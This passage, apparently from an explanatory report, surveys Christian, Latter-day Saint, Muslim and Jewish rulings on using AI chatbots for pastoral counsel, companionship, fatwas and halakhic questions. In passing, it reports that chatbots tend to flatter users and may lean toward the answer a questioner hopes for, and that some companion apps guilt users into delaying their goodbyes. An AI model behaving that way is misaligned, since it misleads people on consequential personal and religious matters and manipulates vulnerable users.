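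One resolution bears on chatbots. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church* (2026) approves of digital tools as aids to ministry but says they "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members". The messengers who voted for it were thinking mainly of online worship. Religion News Service (2026) reported that they also affirmed in-person baptism and Communion and rejected virtual substitutes. Jeremy Pierre, who served on the committee that prepared the resolutions, told the Illinois Baptist that separating people from one another is dehumanising because it reduces a three-dimensional relationship to a two-dimensional image. The resolution's wording would also cover a chatbot that gave pastoral advice, though messengers could have voted for it without considering chatbots.

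Alabama's Baptists were more direct in a resolution on AI, which messengers adopted without changes at their state convention in Trussville on 17 and 18 November 2026. The resolution warns against reliance on chatbots and calls church fellowship irreplaceable, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). It also warns about deception and job losses, and describes AI as a tool under Christ's lordship.

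Individual Baptists and evangelicals sometimes use stronger language than any of these bodies. After leaving the ERLC, Russell Moore wrote in an essay on AI companions that Christians were "sleepwalking into a future the Bible describes as hell". The essay has no official standing.

Outside the United States, Protestant and Anglican leaders have also backed general statements on AI. In June 2023 the central committee of the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, called on governments to regulate AI. In April 2024 Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and the senior bishop of the Church of England, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020, before ChatGPT. The Call's signatories agree that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. This principle would rule out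 a companion that poses as human, but not one that users know is software.

### The Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, based in Utah, is not Protestant. Its members believe that God restored the original Christian church through the prophet Joseph Smith in the nineteenth century, and that living prophets and apostles still lead it. Its highest governing bodies are the First Presidency, made up of the church's president and his counsellors, and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles.

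David A. Bednar, a Latter-day Saint apostle, warned young adults about AI companions in a worldwide broadcast from Brigham Young University–Idaho on 3 November 2024, nearly three months before the Vatican published its note. He compared relationships with AI companions to carbon monoxide, a silent killer. "It does not like you. It does not care about you," he said, according to the church's newspaper, Church News (2024).

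Bednar thought such companions attract people partly because they are always available and lack the complications of real relationships. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point in his January message, over a year later, but Bednar spoke more directly about marriage than Leo has. Deseret News (2024), which the church also owns, quotes his warning that "counterfeit emotional intimacy may displace real-life emotional intimacy". He said some people break the exclusive commitment to a spouse without realising it, because they assume a virtual companion "does not count as another person".

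On this argument, a husband who confides only in a chatbot wrongs his wife even though nobody is on the other side, because he gives the software an intimacy that belongs to the marriage. The argument doesn't depend on whether a chatbot could ever be conscious. It leaves open how much confiding is too much, since many husbands also keep diaries or tell friends things they don't tell their wives.

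Bednar's other main argument was about moral agency, the ability to choose and act for oneself. Latter-day Saints believe that people are on earth partly to learn to use it well. In *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024), the church's official account of the talk, he warns that AI will treat a user as "an object to be acted upon, if you let it". Companion apps that make users feel guilty to delay their goodbyes, as in the Harvard experiments, are a clear example of what he feared.

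On 16 December 2025 the church added a section on AI to its General Handbook. The section includes the sentence "interactions with AI cannot substitute for meaningful relationships with God and others". The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists four principles for members carrying out church assignments:

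- Members who use AI should do so in positive and uplifting ways that are consistent with the church's standards and teachings.
- AI cannot replace the personal work and spiritual guidance behind inspired talks, lessons, prayers or blessings. It can help with research, editing, translation and similar tasks.
- Leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. Competent professionals may help instead.
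- Nobody should enter sensitive information, such as confidential communications, into AI tools that the church does not provide or manage.

The rule on talks affects far more people than a Baptist rule on sermons would, because ordinary Latter-day Saints take turns speaking at Sunday worship. The rule on advice stops a bishop from relying on a chatbot to tell a couple how to handle their debts, but it does not stop the couple from asking one themselves.

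Gerrit W. Gong, another apostle, addressed that second case in a video the church published on 7 June 2026. He said that nobody should sit alone with an AI chatbot and be emotionally dependent on it. He expressed compassion for people who confide in chatbots and urged them to set boundaries and put real conversations first. Deseret News (2026) also quotes him as saying that "we move into a gray area" when we think AI can counsel us on which job to take or whom to marry, though he did not forbid such questions.

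Gong's religious reason for caution resembles the worry about flattery. He said that God is not a chatbot that gives the answers it thinks people want to hear. Gong asks members to think a question through for themselves and then seek spiritual confirmation. Someone who asked a chatbot about a marriage proposal might still take both steps, but would skip them by accepting its first answer.

The church supports some uses of AI. In March 2025 it added its own AI search assistant to the online handbook and told users to verify the answers, Church News (2025) reported. The church's *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence* states that AI can help people search for truth but does not replace divinely appointed sources. Gong set limits in November 2025, when the church was restricting the use of AI in images of deity and in talks for worship and conferences, according to Deseret News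 (2025). In August 2026 he told professors at Brigham Young University that AI was among the university's "greatest opportunities", according to the Daily Herald's *We can embrace this opportunity* (2026).

### Why they want people to do this work

Southern Baptists and Latter-day Saints disagree about much, including what counts as scripture, but give similar reasons for these limits. Both teach that God made human beings in his image, or as his children, and that no machine shares this status. The Brentwood document infers that a minister should treat people as more than "problems to be solved". The shared belief explains why a chatbot is not a person's equal, but it does not show that talking to one is harmful, since Christians also enjoy dogs, novels and other things not made in God's image.

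To show that chatbots do harm, the churches must also claim that people need one another's company and that chatbots displace it. The ERLC's researchers cite the line in Genesis that it is not good for man to be alone. The Southern Baptist resolution on gathering in person cites 2 John, a short New Testament letter whose writer says he would rather visit his readers than use paper and ink. The text is apt because he sent the letter anyway. Early Christians used the communication technology they had without treating it as equal to a visit.

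The resolution also makes an exception for people who are "providentially hindered" from attending, such as the sick. These people often have the strongest case for a chatbot's company. By the messengers' reasoning, members should visit them and could use digital tools as an aid. Whether a chatbot makes a housebound person more or less likely to welcome those visits is an empirical question.

The churches also believe that God calls particular people to preach and counsel, and works through them. For Southern Baptists, preparing a sermon is an act of worship that changes the preacher. Bednar says much the same about ordinary members, whose purpose in preparing a talk is to become what God intends, not to produce impressive content. Evidence that AI writes better sermons would therefore not answer either church's argument. The argument is weaker for counselling, because a woman in distress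 may care more about whether the advice is good than about what giving it does for her counsellor. The ERLC's researchers respond only by arguing that her church can give her something better.

### Who can enforce the advice

Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, so pastors don't have to tell their congregations when they use AI on a sermon, though the Brentwood drafters think they should. The churches cooperate voluntarily to support missions and theological education, according to *2026 SBC Annual Meeting Report*, by a pastor who writes as Adam (2026).

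The convention has more control over the institutions it owns than over local churches. When the messengers limited the office of pastor to men in 2000, the limit bound seminaries and mission boards but not local churches, according to *How women pastors became public enemy No. 1 in the SBC* (Smietana, 2026). The presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported the Brentwood Statement and could write its principles into rules for students and staff. Future pastors might then have to learn these norms as part of their training.

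The convention's main sanction against a local church is to end the relationship. It expelled Saddleback Church in California, which had women on its staff with the title of pastor, by finding that it was no longer in "friendly cooperation". The convention has taken no comparable step over AI, and the messengers would first have to agree that a church's use of it was serious enough to justify expulsion.

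The Latter-day Saints can act more quickly because their senior leaders oversee one handbook for 32,000 congregations and nearly 18 million members. Deseret News reported that several religious leaders at a summit on AI ethics in Athens in May 2026 were surprised to learn that the handbook existed. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, praised the church's efficiency. Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition hoped to learn from its principles, but she and others saw that evangelicals could not easily copy the church's system. She was also baffled that leaders were not discussing the problems chatbots cause for Black and Latino children.

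Even a centralized church has limited reach over its members' private use of AI. Higher leaders can correct a bishop who relies on AI to advise his members, because he holds an office under them. But the handbook's four principles apply to church assignments, so they don't cover a married member who talks to an AI companion at night. Bednar's teaching about marriage does, but the bishop will probably hear about the companion only if the member or his wife brings it up.

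## What do Islamic authorities rule?

Muslim authorities have written much more about AI counsel than about AI companionship, and most of that writing concerns fatwas. A Muslim who asks a chatbot whether she may break her fast, or whether her marriage is over, wants to know what God's law requires. Islamic scholars have long had rules about who may answer such questions.

### What makes an answer a fatwa

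A fatwa applies a ruling of Islamic law to one person's circumstances. AbdulRahman al-Sharif (2026) explains in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's Iftaa Department, that a mufti therefore has to consider the person, the setting and the likely consequences. For example, a book can state that illness excuses a Muslim from fasting in Ramadan, but a mufti tells a particular man with diabetes whether he is ill enough, and whether he should make up the days later or feed the poor instead.

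Scholars also set conditions for who may answer religious questions. The Jordanian mufti Sa'eid Farhan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a mufti must be a Muslim who is trustworthy, of sound mind and *mukallaf*, meaning answerable before God for his actions. Software is not answerable to God, and Farhan adds that it is not alive. He also believes that God helps a devout mufti tell truth from falsehood, and he asks how a machine could receive such inspiration.

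The mufti's accountability protects the person who asks. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet says that when someone gives a ruling without knowledge, the sin falls on the person who gave it. A Muslim who follows a qualified mufti in good faith has met their obligation under Islamic law even if the mufti is mistaken, but nobody takes on that responsibility when they follow a chatbot.

Farhan's conditions for issuing fatwas cover both learning and character, so accuracy alone could never qualify a chatbot. He would also reject a careless mufti, who may know less law than a good chatbot and whose accountability does not make his answers correct.

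### Egypt's rulings on fatwas and the Quran

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta ruled on 22 September 2025 that Islamic law does not permit people to rely on AI applications for a fatwa. Nazir Ayyad, the Grand Mufti, gave the ruling in *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, answering a Muslim who often put legal questions to several of these applications and asked whether this was allowed. Dar al-Ifta later ruled on AI and the Quran.

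In the English version, Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Ayyad reasons that AI is lawful in principle because the Quran says that God has put everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service. Each use of AI then takes on the legal status of its purpose. He treats fatwas as a special case because they require a sound method, which AI applications lack, so their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. Rulings that rest on local custom also have to change when the custom does, and Ayyad thinks no application can take account of time, place and circumstance as a trained mufti can.

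Ayyad limits this conclusion to "current applications". He also cites a maxim that a ruling applies only as long as its cause exists. If the cause here is that AI makes mistakes, a later mufti could rule differently once AI made very few. But Ayyad also writes that nobody can be relied on without a mufti's qualifications, which include being an accountable Muslim. Applied to software, that rule would exclude even a chatbot that made no mistakes.

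The second ruling came in January 2026, after someone asked whether AI tools may interpret verses of the Quran. Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that Dar al-Ifta forbade Muslims to rely "independently or entirely" on interpretations from tools such as ChatGPT. It gave several reasons:

- AI models process text statistically and do not truly understand the Quran.
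- They draw on material in many languages, written by people with different methods. Some of it is distorted, and some comes from unqualified authors, as Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* explains.
- Users cannot tell where an interpretation came from or check whether it is accurate, and no specialist supervises the output.
- A wrong interpretation attributes to the Quran something it does not mean.

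The last reason explains why Dar al-Ifta treats the matter so seriously. Muslims regard the Quran as God's own speech, so misreporting its meaning is worse than an ordinary factual mistake, such as getting the date of a battle wrong. Someone who invents a command falsely attributes it to God.

Ayyad's ruling is narrower than headlines about a "ban" suggest. He objected to relying "solely" on AI and told Muslims to consult established commentaries, trusted scholars or accredited institutions, according to Ata in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*. Under that wording, a student could use a chatbot to find what a classical commentator wrote about a verse and then read the commentary. She would break the rule, without anyone else knowing, if she accepted the chatbot's own explanation and looked no further.

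Dar al-Ifta accepts other uses of AI with the Quran. In *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic mushafs* (copies of the Quran), it allows AI-generated recitations that help people memorise the text. It also answers questions from Muslims abroad through its own app, FatwaPro.

Egyptian officials have since repeated the position several times. In July 2026 Mustafa Abdel-Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's advisory committee, called ChatGPT an important advance but only a research aid, according to Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026). He compared religion to medicine, where people should rely only on a doctor. That comparison is weaker than it once was, because many people now ask chatbots medical questions too. Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the head of Egypt's Supreme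 Council for Islamic Affairs said AI tools were not an approved religious reference.

### Family disputes

Ayyad also discusses families in *Resolving Family Issues*, an article rather than a fatwa. It describes a husband who asks an AI system whether he or his wife is in the right, a wife who wants an immediate religious answer to a dispute, and a teenager who turns to a chatbot before speaking to a parent. Ayyad fears that someone who reads that a spouse is sinful, or that a divorce has taken effect, may act on it at once and break up a family.

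A question about marriage may come from years of disagreement, money trouble or worry about children. Ayyad thinks the couple may need mediation before a ruling. The Quran tells Muslims who fear a breach between husband and wife to appoint one arbiter from each family. A chatbot that answers the legal question immediately may lead the couple to skip this step.

He says AI can help people find sources, understand different scholarly opinions and work out what to ask a scholar. He thinks parents should teach a teenager that asking a chatbot about religion "is not necessarily wrong", but that a serious personal matter should then go to a qualified person. He also asks scholars to communicate better, since telling people to stay away from technology is not enough.

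### A divorce spoken in anger

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband shouted "you are divorced" during an argument and now regrets it. She asks whether the divorce counts. In classical Islamic law a husband can end a marriage by pronouncing a divorce, so the words may have changed her legal position. A chatbot could accurately reply that most jurists consider a divorce spoken in anger valid and still be wrong about her marriage.

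Whether a divorce pronounced in anger counts depends on how angry the husband was. Ibn al-Qayyim, a jurist in fourteenth-century Damascus, distinguished three cases. The divorce counts if the husband was annoyed but knew what he was saying and meant it. It does not count if he was too enraged to know what he was saying. Jurists disagree about the case in between, where he knew what he was saying but had largely lost control of himself. Most held that the divorce counts, but Ibn al-Qayyim held that it does not.

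A mufti would therefore ask, among other things, what the husband remembers, whether he was behaving unlike himself and whether he had been thinking of divorce beforehand.

| What a mufti would ask | How it changes the answer |
|---|---|
| What were his exact words? | Sunni jurists generally hold that clear words take effect whatever he meant by them. "Go back to your family" counts only if he intended a divorce, and a threat to divorce her later does not count. |
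| Has he divorced her before? | After a first or second divorce he can take her back during a waiting period, usually three menstrual cycles. After a third he cannot, and they may remarry only if she has since married another man and that marriage has ended. |
| Did he say it once or three times? | Most classical Sunni jurists counted three pronouncements at once as three divorces. Egyptian law has counted them as one since 1929. |
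| Had they consummated the marriage? | If not, there is no waiting period, and they would need a new marriage contract to reunite. |
| Which school and which country's law do they follow? | Twelver Shia law, which most Shia Muslims follow, requires a set formula and two witnesses, so words shouted in a kitchen would rarely be enough. Jordanian law disregards a divorce by a man whose anger has disordered his speech and behaviour. |

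A chatbot's wrong answer about whether a woman is divorced can have serious consequences. If she wrongly believes she is divorced, she may leave home and could even marry someone else while still married. If she wrongly believes she is still married, the couple may go on living together after their marriage has ended under the law they follow.

Jordan's official ruling on AI fatwas similarly argues that AI programs cannot understand a person's particular circumstances, whereas a qualified mufti asks questions before he answers, according to Al Anbat News' *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts*. This objection to current chatbots is weaker than it appears, because a chatbot can also ask questions, and a developer could instruct one to work through every row of the table.

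A chatbot would still hear only from the wife. The ruling depends mainly on her husband's state of mind, and a mufti can ask to speak to him. If the two give different accounts, a court has to settle the facts, because a mufti can only rule on what people tell him. Researchers have found that chatbots tend to flatter users, so a chatbot may also pick up which answer she hopes for and lean towards it. Farhan reports that AI has failed in practical experiments on divorce questions, but he doesn't describe the experiments.

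Some women may have a good reason to ask online first. Alexandre Caeiro, a scholar at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, suggests that women with little access to male religious authorities may be among those who gain most from websites that put people in touch with muftis. Ahmed (2024), in *Fatwā and AI*, extends the argument to chatbots, which could bring guidance to remote areas, though he still wants a human mufti to judge each situation. On Ayyad's advice, the woman in the example could use a chatbot to prepare her question, but should not decide whether to leave her husband based on its answer.

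### What muftis themselves may do with AI

The Egyptian fatwa is addressed to the person asking, while al-Sharif's article for the Jordanian department is mostly about the mufti. Al-Sharif allows muftis to use AI to collect jurists' opinions, index evidence, search past fatwas and clarify what a disagreement is about. The mufti must review everything the software produces, and should avoid using it on major new questions except to understand the facts. He may not delegate the ruling or relay one he does not understand.

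Al-Sharif also wants muftis to tell the questioner when they have used AI, and to make clear that the ruling comes from human reasoning. The Brentwood Statement, written by Southern Baptists, gives pastors similar advice about sermons. The advice would matter more for fatwas, since a person may end a marriage because of one.

His article does not have the force of a fatwa from the department, and Farhan's includes a notice that it is the author's own opinion. The ruling that Al Anbat News describes has more authority. It warns people against relying on AI or social media as a primary source of fatwas, but allows specialists to use AI for reference.

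Farhan acknowledges that Muslims disagree about whether AI could replace a mufti altogether, though he does not name anyone who would permit it. Egypt and Jordan hold similar views partly because their scholars share their work. Al-Sharif based his guidelines on a charter from the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, a Cairo-based network that Ayyad leads. In *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Ayyad described a network conference that produced a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence".

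Nurul Iman Mohd Zain, a lecturer who specialises in Islamic law, takes a similar position in Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*. She says AI is permissible only as an aid for organising sources and comparing texts, and argues that a fatwa also needs moral judgment and knowledge of the community. This is an academic's view, not a ruling by one of Malaysia's fatwa councils. An error taken from a chatbot would be especially serious for those councils because their fatwas can become state law.

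In Indonesia, the guidance comes from the Ministry of Religious Affairs. Layli (2026) reports in *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* that Muchlis M. Hanafi, a director at the ministry, said understanding Islam requires context, method and wisdom, which technology cannot fully replace. The ministry told people to take questions that need a legal ruling to scholars and religious institutions. It is not itself a fatwa council, unlike bodies such as the Indonesian Ulema Council.

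Clerics in Qom, the centre of Shia scholarship in Iran, have been more enthusiastic. In *Chat GPMufti*, a commentary from ChatGPT's early years for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Martin Pimentel writes that leading clerics there said AI could play a complementary role in issuing fatwas, and that the city's seminary partnered with an AI research centre. They too described AI as a tool for scholars. Most Twelver Shia Muslims choose one senior living scholar and follow his rulings. Software that searched only that scholar's published rulings would avoid one of Dar al-Ifta's objections, that AI mixes contradictory sources.

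Gulf governments have tried automated religious services while keeping control over who may issue a fatwa. Pimentel reports that Dubai set up a "Virtual Ifta" service in 2019 and closed it within two years. Saudi Arabia's Manara robot answers questions at Mecca's Grand Mosque and can connect visitors to senior clerics by video. Ata reported in *Seeking a fatwa?* that the UAE Fatwa Council urged Muslims in July 2026 to seek rulings only from official national institutions. The council was warning about social media and anonymous accounts, but its advice would also exclude general-purpose chatbots.

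### AI friends, partners and intimacy

No state fatwa authority or international council appears to have published a ruling in English or Arabic on AI friends, AI partners or sexual intimacy with a chatbot. The closest international text is *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI in general. It was adopted in Doha in May 2025 by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The resolution permits AI by default, subject to six conditions. These include that AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, protect information, and be honest and transparent.

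The academy does not mention companions, but its conditions could apply to them. Most Muslim jurists would find that an app selling erotic role-play fails the first condition. An app that uses guilt to stop users saying goodbye, as several did in the Harvard experiments, would have trouble meeting the condition on harm. A companion that helped a shy man practise conversation might satisfy all six conditions.

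Individual scholars have gone further. On SeekersGuidance, an online school of Islamic learning, Irshaad Sedick answered a question about whether a Muslim may form a friendly or romantic attachment to an AI character if the conversations are not explicit. In *Is It Permissible to Develop an Emotional Attachment to an AI Character?*, he replied that friendly interaction with AI as a tool is not forbidden in itself, but that emotional or romantic attachment "can be problematic". Islam restricts romance to marriage between a man and a woman, he wrote, and attachment to software may draw a person away from human relationships. The second concern is close to Pope Leo XIV's warning about losing the desire for company, and neither man cites a study for it.

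The first reason applies even to a user with strong friendships. Under Islamic law, marriage is a contract between two people who can consent to it, so a Muslim could not make a relationship with a chatbot girlfriend lawful by marrying it. Farhan argues that software cannot be a mufti because it is not legally accountable, and by the same reasoning it could not be a spouse.

Another questioner asked whether someone who uses a chatbot for sexual role-play faces the same consequences as an adulterer. In *Will AI Chatbots Have the Same Consequence As An Adulterer?*, Ilyas Patel said no, but called those who introduce, create or use such programs "very sinful". Islamic law defines adultery as intercourse between two people, and jurists set severe penalties and strict standards of proof for it. David Bednar's warning to Latter-day Saints about virtual companions was broader, since it did not depend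 on sexual role-play.

Patel also blames the people who build these programs. He quotes a hadith in which anyone who calls others to misguidance bears sins like those of everyone who follows him, while the followers' own sins are not reduced. By this reasoning, a developer's guilt grows with the number of users. Leo also holds designers and investors responsible, but for exploiting people's attention rather than for sexual sin.

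Individual scholars wrote both answers, and a second scholar at SeekersGuidance approved each one. Neither has the authority of a ruling from Dar al-Ifta or the Jordanian department. Sedick does not say how much friendliness amounts to attachment, or what a housebound widow should do if a chatbot provides most of her company. Dar al-Ifta accepts questions from the public, so one question about an AI friend could lead to the first official ruling.

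## What do Jewish authorities rule?

Judaism has no single authority who rules for all Jews, so a Jew who asks whether she may put religious questions to a chatbot must first decide whose answer counts. The three largest movements in the United States, Orthodox, Conservative and Reform, have their own rabbis and institutions and give halakha (Jewish law) different weight. Sara Wolkenfeld, chief learning officer of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, sees this as a problem. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), she says it is "not clear whose job it is" to think about AI.

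A responsum carries weight only among Jews who accept the rabbi or committee behind it. David Bashevkin, host of the Jewish podcast 18Forty, says that when people call themselves rabbis, the first thing to ask is "in whose eyes?" In his view, rabbis get their authority from the community they lead, and the great scholars of the past became authorities because students and later generations chose to follow them. He concludes that AI could never become a rabbi, however much it knew.

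### The Conservative ruling of 2019

Conservative Judaism treats halakha as binding but is more willing than Orthodoxy to change it. On 19 June 2019 its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved the responsum *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* by 18 votes to none. In it, Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) considered whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, whether machines may make life-and-death decisions, and whether a robot could perform a religious duty or count as a person.

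Nevins started from a principle in the Talmud, the main collection of ancient rabbinic law and debate, that nobody can act as another person's agent in committing a sin. If a man sends a friend to steal, the friend is the thief, because the law against theft applies to him and he could have refused. The Talmud contrasts such an agent with a courtyard, which has no duties and no choice, and Nevins thought a machine was more like the courtyard. In a passage that Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprints, he writes that it would be absurd to punish a courtyard for "stealing" a goat, or to whip a self-driving car for murder. AI "functions like a tool", so the person who uses it remains liable.

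Nevins was thinking mainly of cars, weapons and household appliances, but the same reasoning would make people responsible for acting on a chatbot's advice.

Nevins also discussed the golem, a creature that rabbis in Jewish legend make from earth and bring to life. Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi born in the seventeenth century, decided that a golem could not be one of the ten people needed for communal prayer. Nevins took this to show that resembling a person does not give something a person's status. A robot may bring a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, but that person must do the praying. He applied the same rule to visiting the sick and comforting mourners, where a machine may help but a human being must begin and complete the act. By this rule, someone who had a chatbot send messages to a bereaved friend would not have met halakha's requirement to comfort mourners.

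The committee does not appear to have replaced this ruling. Nevins has not added another responsum on AI to his list, which runs to May 2026. The Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, lists responsa from 2023 and 2024 on electric cars, cannabis and lab-grown milk, but none on AI. In New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, Nevins acknowledged that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years.

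### Reform and Orthodox guidance

Reform Judaism leaves more to individual conscience, and its responsa are advisory. Feivel Strauss, a rabbi in Palm Beach, asked the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), the Reform rabbis' association, whether he could take credit for poems he had created with AI for prayer services. The CCAR's responsa committee, in *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, compared him to a homeowner who says "I built this house" after hiring a contractor. The committee said his congregation would assume he had written the poems himself, so he had to tell them about the AI.

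The committee called concealment a form of deception, which Jewish law prohibits. It cited the Talmud's view that deceiving people with words is worse than cheating them of money, because it harms the person and not just their finances. It suggested disclosures such as "I created this poem using AI". The Reform rabbis went further than the Southern Baptists' Brentwood Statement by calling silence fraud. The CCAR notes that its responsa do not necessarily reflect its current policy. It devoted the autumn 2025 issue of its journal to AI and the rabbinate, including an article by Strauss.

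The Orthodox Union, best known for certifying kosher food, released an AI app for Torah study in March 2026 and told users not to rely on it for practical halakha. Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, told an audience there that "one wonders what purpose there is in putting it out", according to Jewish Insider.

Gil Student, who runs the union's Jewish media publications, described a similar difficulty on an 18Forty panel while the union was preparing to test an app. He had wanted its chatbot only to quote from recorded lectures, but was told that nobody wanted that. A hiker who sees the sun going down, for example, wants to know whether he can still say the afternoon prayer. Student expects Orthodox Jews to ask AI such questions whatever rabbis say, as they already ask Google. He also thinks chatbots could help people who are uncomfortable asking a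 rabbi, and would like them to give good answers while encouraging these people to find a human mentor.

### Hasidic bans

Some leaders of strictly Orthodox (Haredi) Jews want their followers to avoid chatbots altogether. In 2023 more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement banned AI, naming OpenAI in particular, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. A rabbi's secretary told Shtetl, which reports on Haredi communities, that the ban affected only New Square, the New York village where the movement is based.

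That June, 25 Haredi rabbis signed a public ban on chatbots, warning that the chatbots' answers were full of heresy, according to the journal Sapir. Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'* reports that rabbis also feared chatbots would replace the custom of taking halakhic questions to one's own rabbi.

The Gur Hasidic dynasty issued stricter rules in February 2026. Its senior rabbis called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They forbade any "dialogue" with AI by phone, computer or other means, even for work, and judged it more dangerous than unfiltered internet access, Israel National News reported in a longer article. The ban applies whatever the subject of the conversation, so it covers questions about a spreadsheet as well as talks with an AI companion.

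In May 2026 Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, said people who use AI were "descending directly into hell", according to Tikvah (2026). The Forward reported that yeshiva leaders in the United States had committed to a communal fast day over AI, in addition to the six in the Jewish calendar, but had not announced a date.

### Can software give a ruling?

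Rabbis who don't ban chatbots still disagree about whether a chatbot could ever decide a question of halakha. Chaim Hillel Raskin, rabbi of the Chabad Hasidic community in Petach Tikvah, Israel, says it could not. He writes in *AI Paskening Halacha* (to *pasken* is to give a ruling) that a rabbi must know the sources, the details of the question, and how the law applies to the questioner's circumstances and level of observance. Rabbis often gave conflicting rulings on the same question to people in different situations. Even before AI, they were reluctant to answer some questions from strangers by phone or text.

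Raskin's further reasons concern the rabbi himself. Rabbis learn much of their skill through apprenticeship, and each community has its own tradition. The Torah tells Jews to take their questions to the judges of their own time, and Raskin believes such a judge must be a soul in a body. Like the Jordanian mufti Sa'eid Farhan, he believes that God helps a devout scholar reach the right answer. He tells a story about the Noda Biyehuda, an eighteenth-century rabbi whose challengers tested him with a series of questions. The rabbi answered all of them correctly except one they had invented, because heaven gave him no help with a question that was not real.

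Michael Avraham, an Israeli rabbi who also trained as a physicist, rejects most arguments of this kind. His 2023 *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* replies to two other Israeli rabbis, Yaakov Ariel and Yuval Cherlow, whose objections overlap with Raskin's. He compares resistance to AI rulings with the fear of self-driving cars. People recoil from letting a machine make life-and-death choices even when human drivers would kill more people, and he thinks they mistake this phobia for an ethical objection.

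Avraham says rabbis can test AI for mistakes, for example with the exams that rabbinical candidates take. He answers the objection that AI lacks authority by saying that today's rabbis have no formal authority either. That authority belonged to the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judaism. Modern Jews rely on rabbis as experts, so they could rely on software with the same expertise. He agrees with Bashevkin that a local rabbi's office depends on the community's consent, but says a community could equally appoint a cattle herder.

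Ariel had cited another rabbi's view that it is better for a person to check a Torah scroll and make a mistake than for a computer to check it without error. Avraham calls this absurd. When a reader asked whether he would also accept a ruling from a non-Jew, Avraham said he would if the person knew the law and could be trusted to tell the truth.

Another reader defended Ariel with a better argument than the one about the scroll. He wrote that halakha often follows what people ordinarily consider reasonable, so human judgment helps determine the right answer. For example, Jews breathe air that contains germs, although strict logic might forbid swallowing them. On this view, software that disagreed with competent rabbis could not be more accurate than them. Avraham replied that software might also learn to reason in this inexact way, and that in any case he relies on arguments, whoever makes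 them.

Avraham rejects the objection that a ruling must suit the individual, because he thinks tailoring it is not the rabbi's job. A rabbi should set out the permissible options and the "price" of each, and the questioner should choose. He later modified this position in *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, written after he had seen impressive results from a rabbinic model by the Israeli company Dicta. There he accepts that even presenting the options requires some understanding of the questioner's life. An elderly, conservative rabbi, for example, may misjudge what women's roles in the synagogue mean to a young congregation. AI has no feelings to help it understand people, but Avraham thinks it might learn to imitate a rabbi's response to a person's words and body language.

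### A dairy spoon in the chicken soup

These arguments matter, for example, after a common kitchen accident. Jewish dietary law forbids mixing meat and milk. On a Friday afternoon, a woman expecting guests for the Sabbath meal stirs chicken soup with a spoon she normally uses for dairy.

A rabbi would first ask whether the soup was hot, whether the spoon had touched hot dairy food in the past 24 hours, and whether there was at least sixty times as much soup as the part of the spoon that went in. If the spoon had not touched hot dairy for a day, or there was enough soup, she could generally serve it, though she would have to deal with the spoon separately. Sharp ingredients such as onions can complicate the answer. A chatbot can ask these questions, do the arithmetic and look at a photograph of the pot, so this part of the case favours Avraham.

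Raskin's objection matters more when authorities disagree. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Kraków whose rulings guide most Jews of central and eastern European descent, wrote that he was sometimes lenient when a strict ruling would cause a large financial loss or spoil the Sabbath. A rabbi who knows the family has little money and no other dinner may therefore permit what he would forbid to a neighbour with a full freezer. Raskin writes that it is also wrong to prohibit something unnecessarily, which here would mean throwing away a poor family's meal.

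The woman could tell a chatbot about her finances, but she might not know they were relevant. On Avraham's approach, the chatbot would list the strict and lenient opinions and she would choose. Aryeh Klapper, an Orthodox rabbi on the 18Forty panel, sees a difficulty with this. Many questions have more than one legitimate answer, and a layperson with no way of choosing among them may choose at random or inconsistently. She may also prefer the answer that lets her serve the food.

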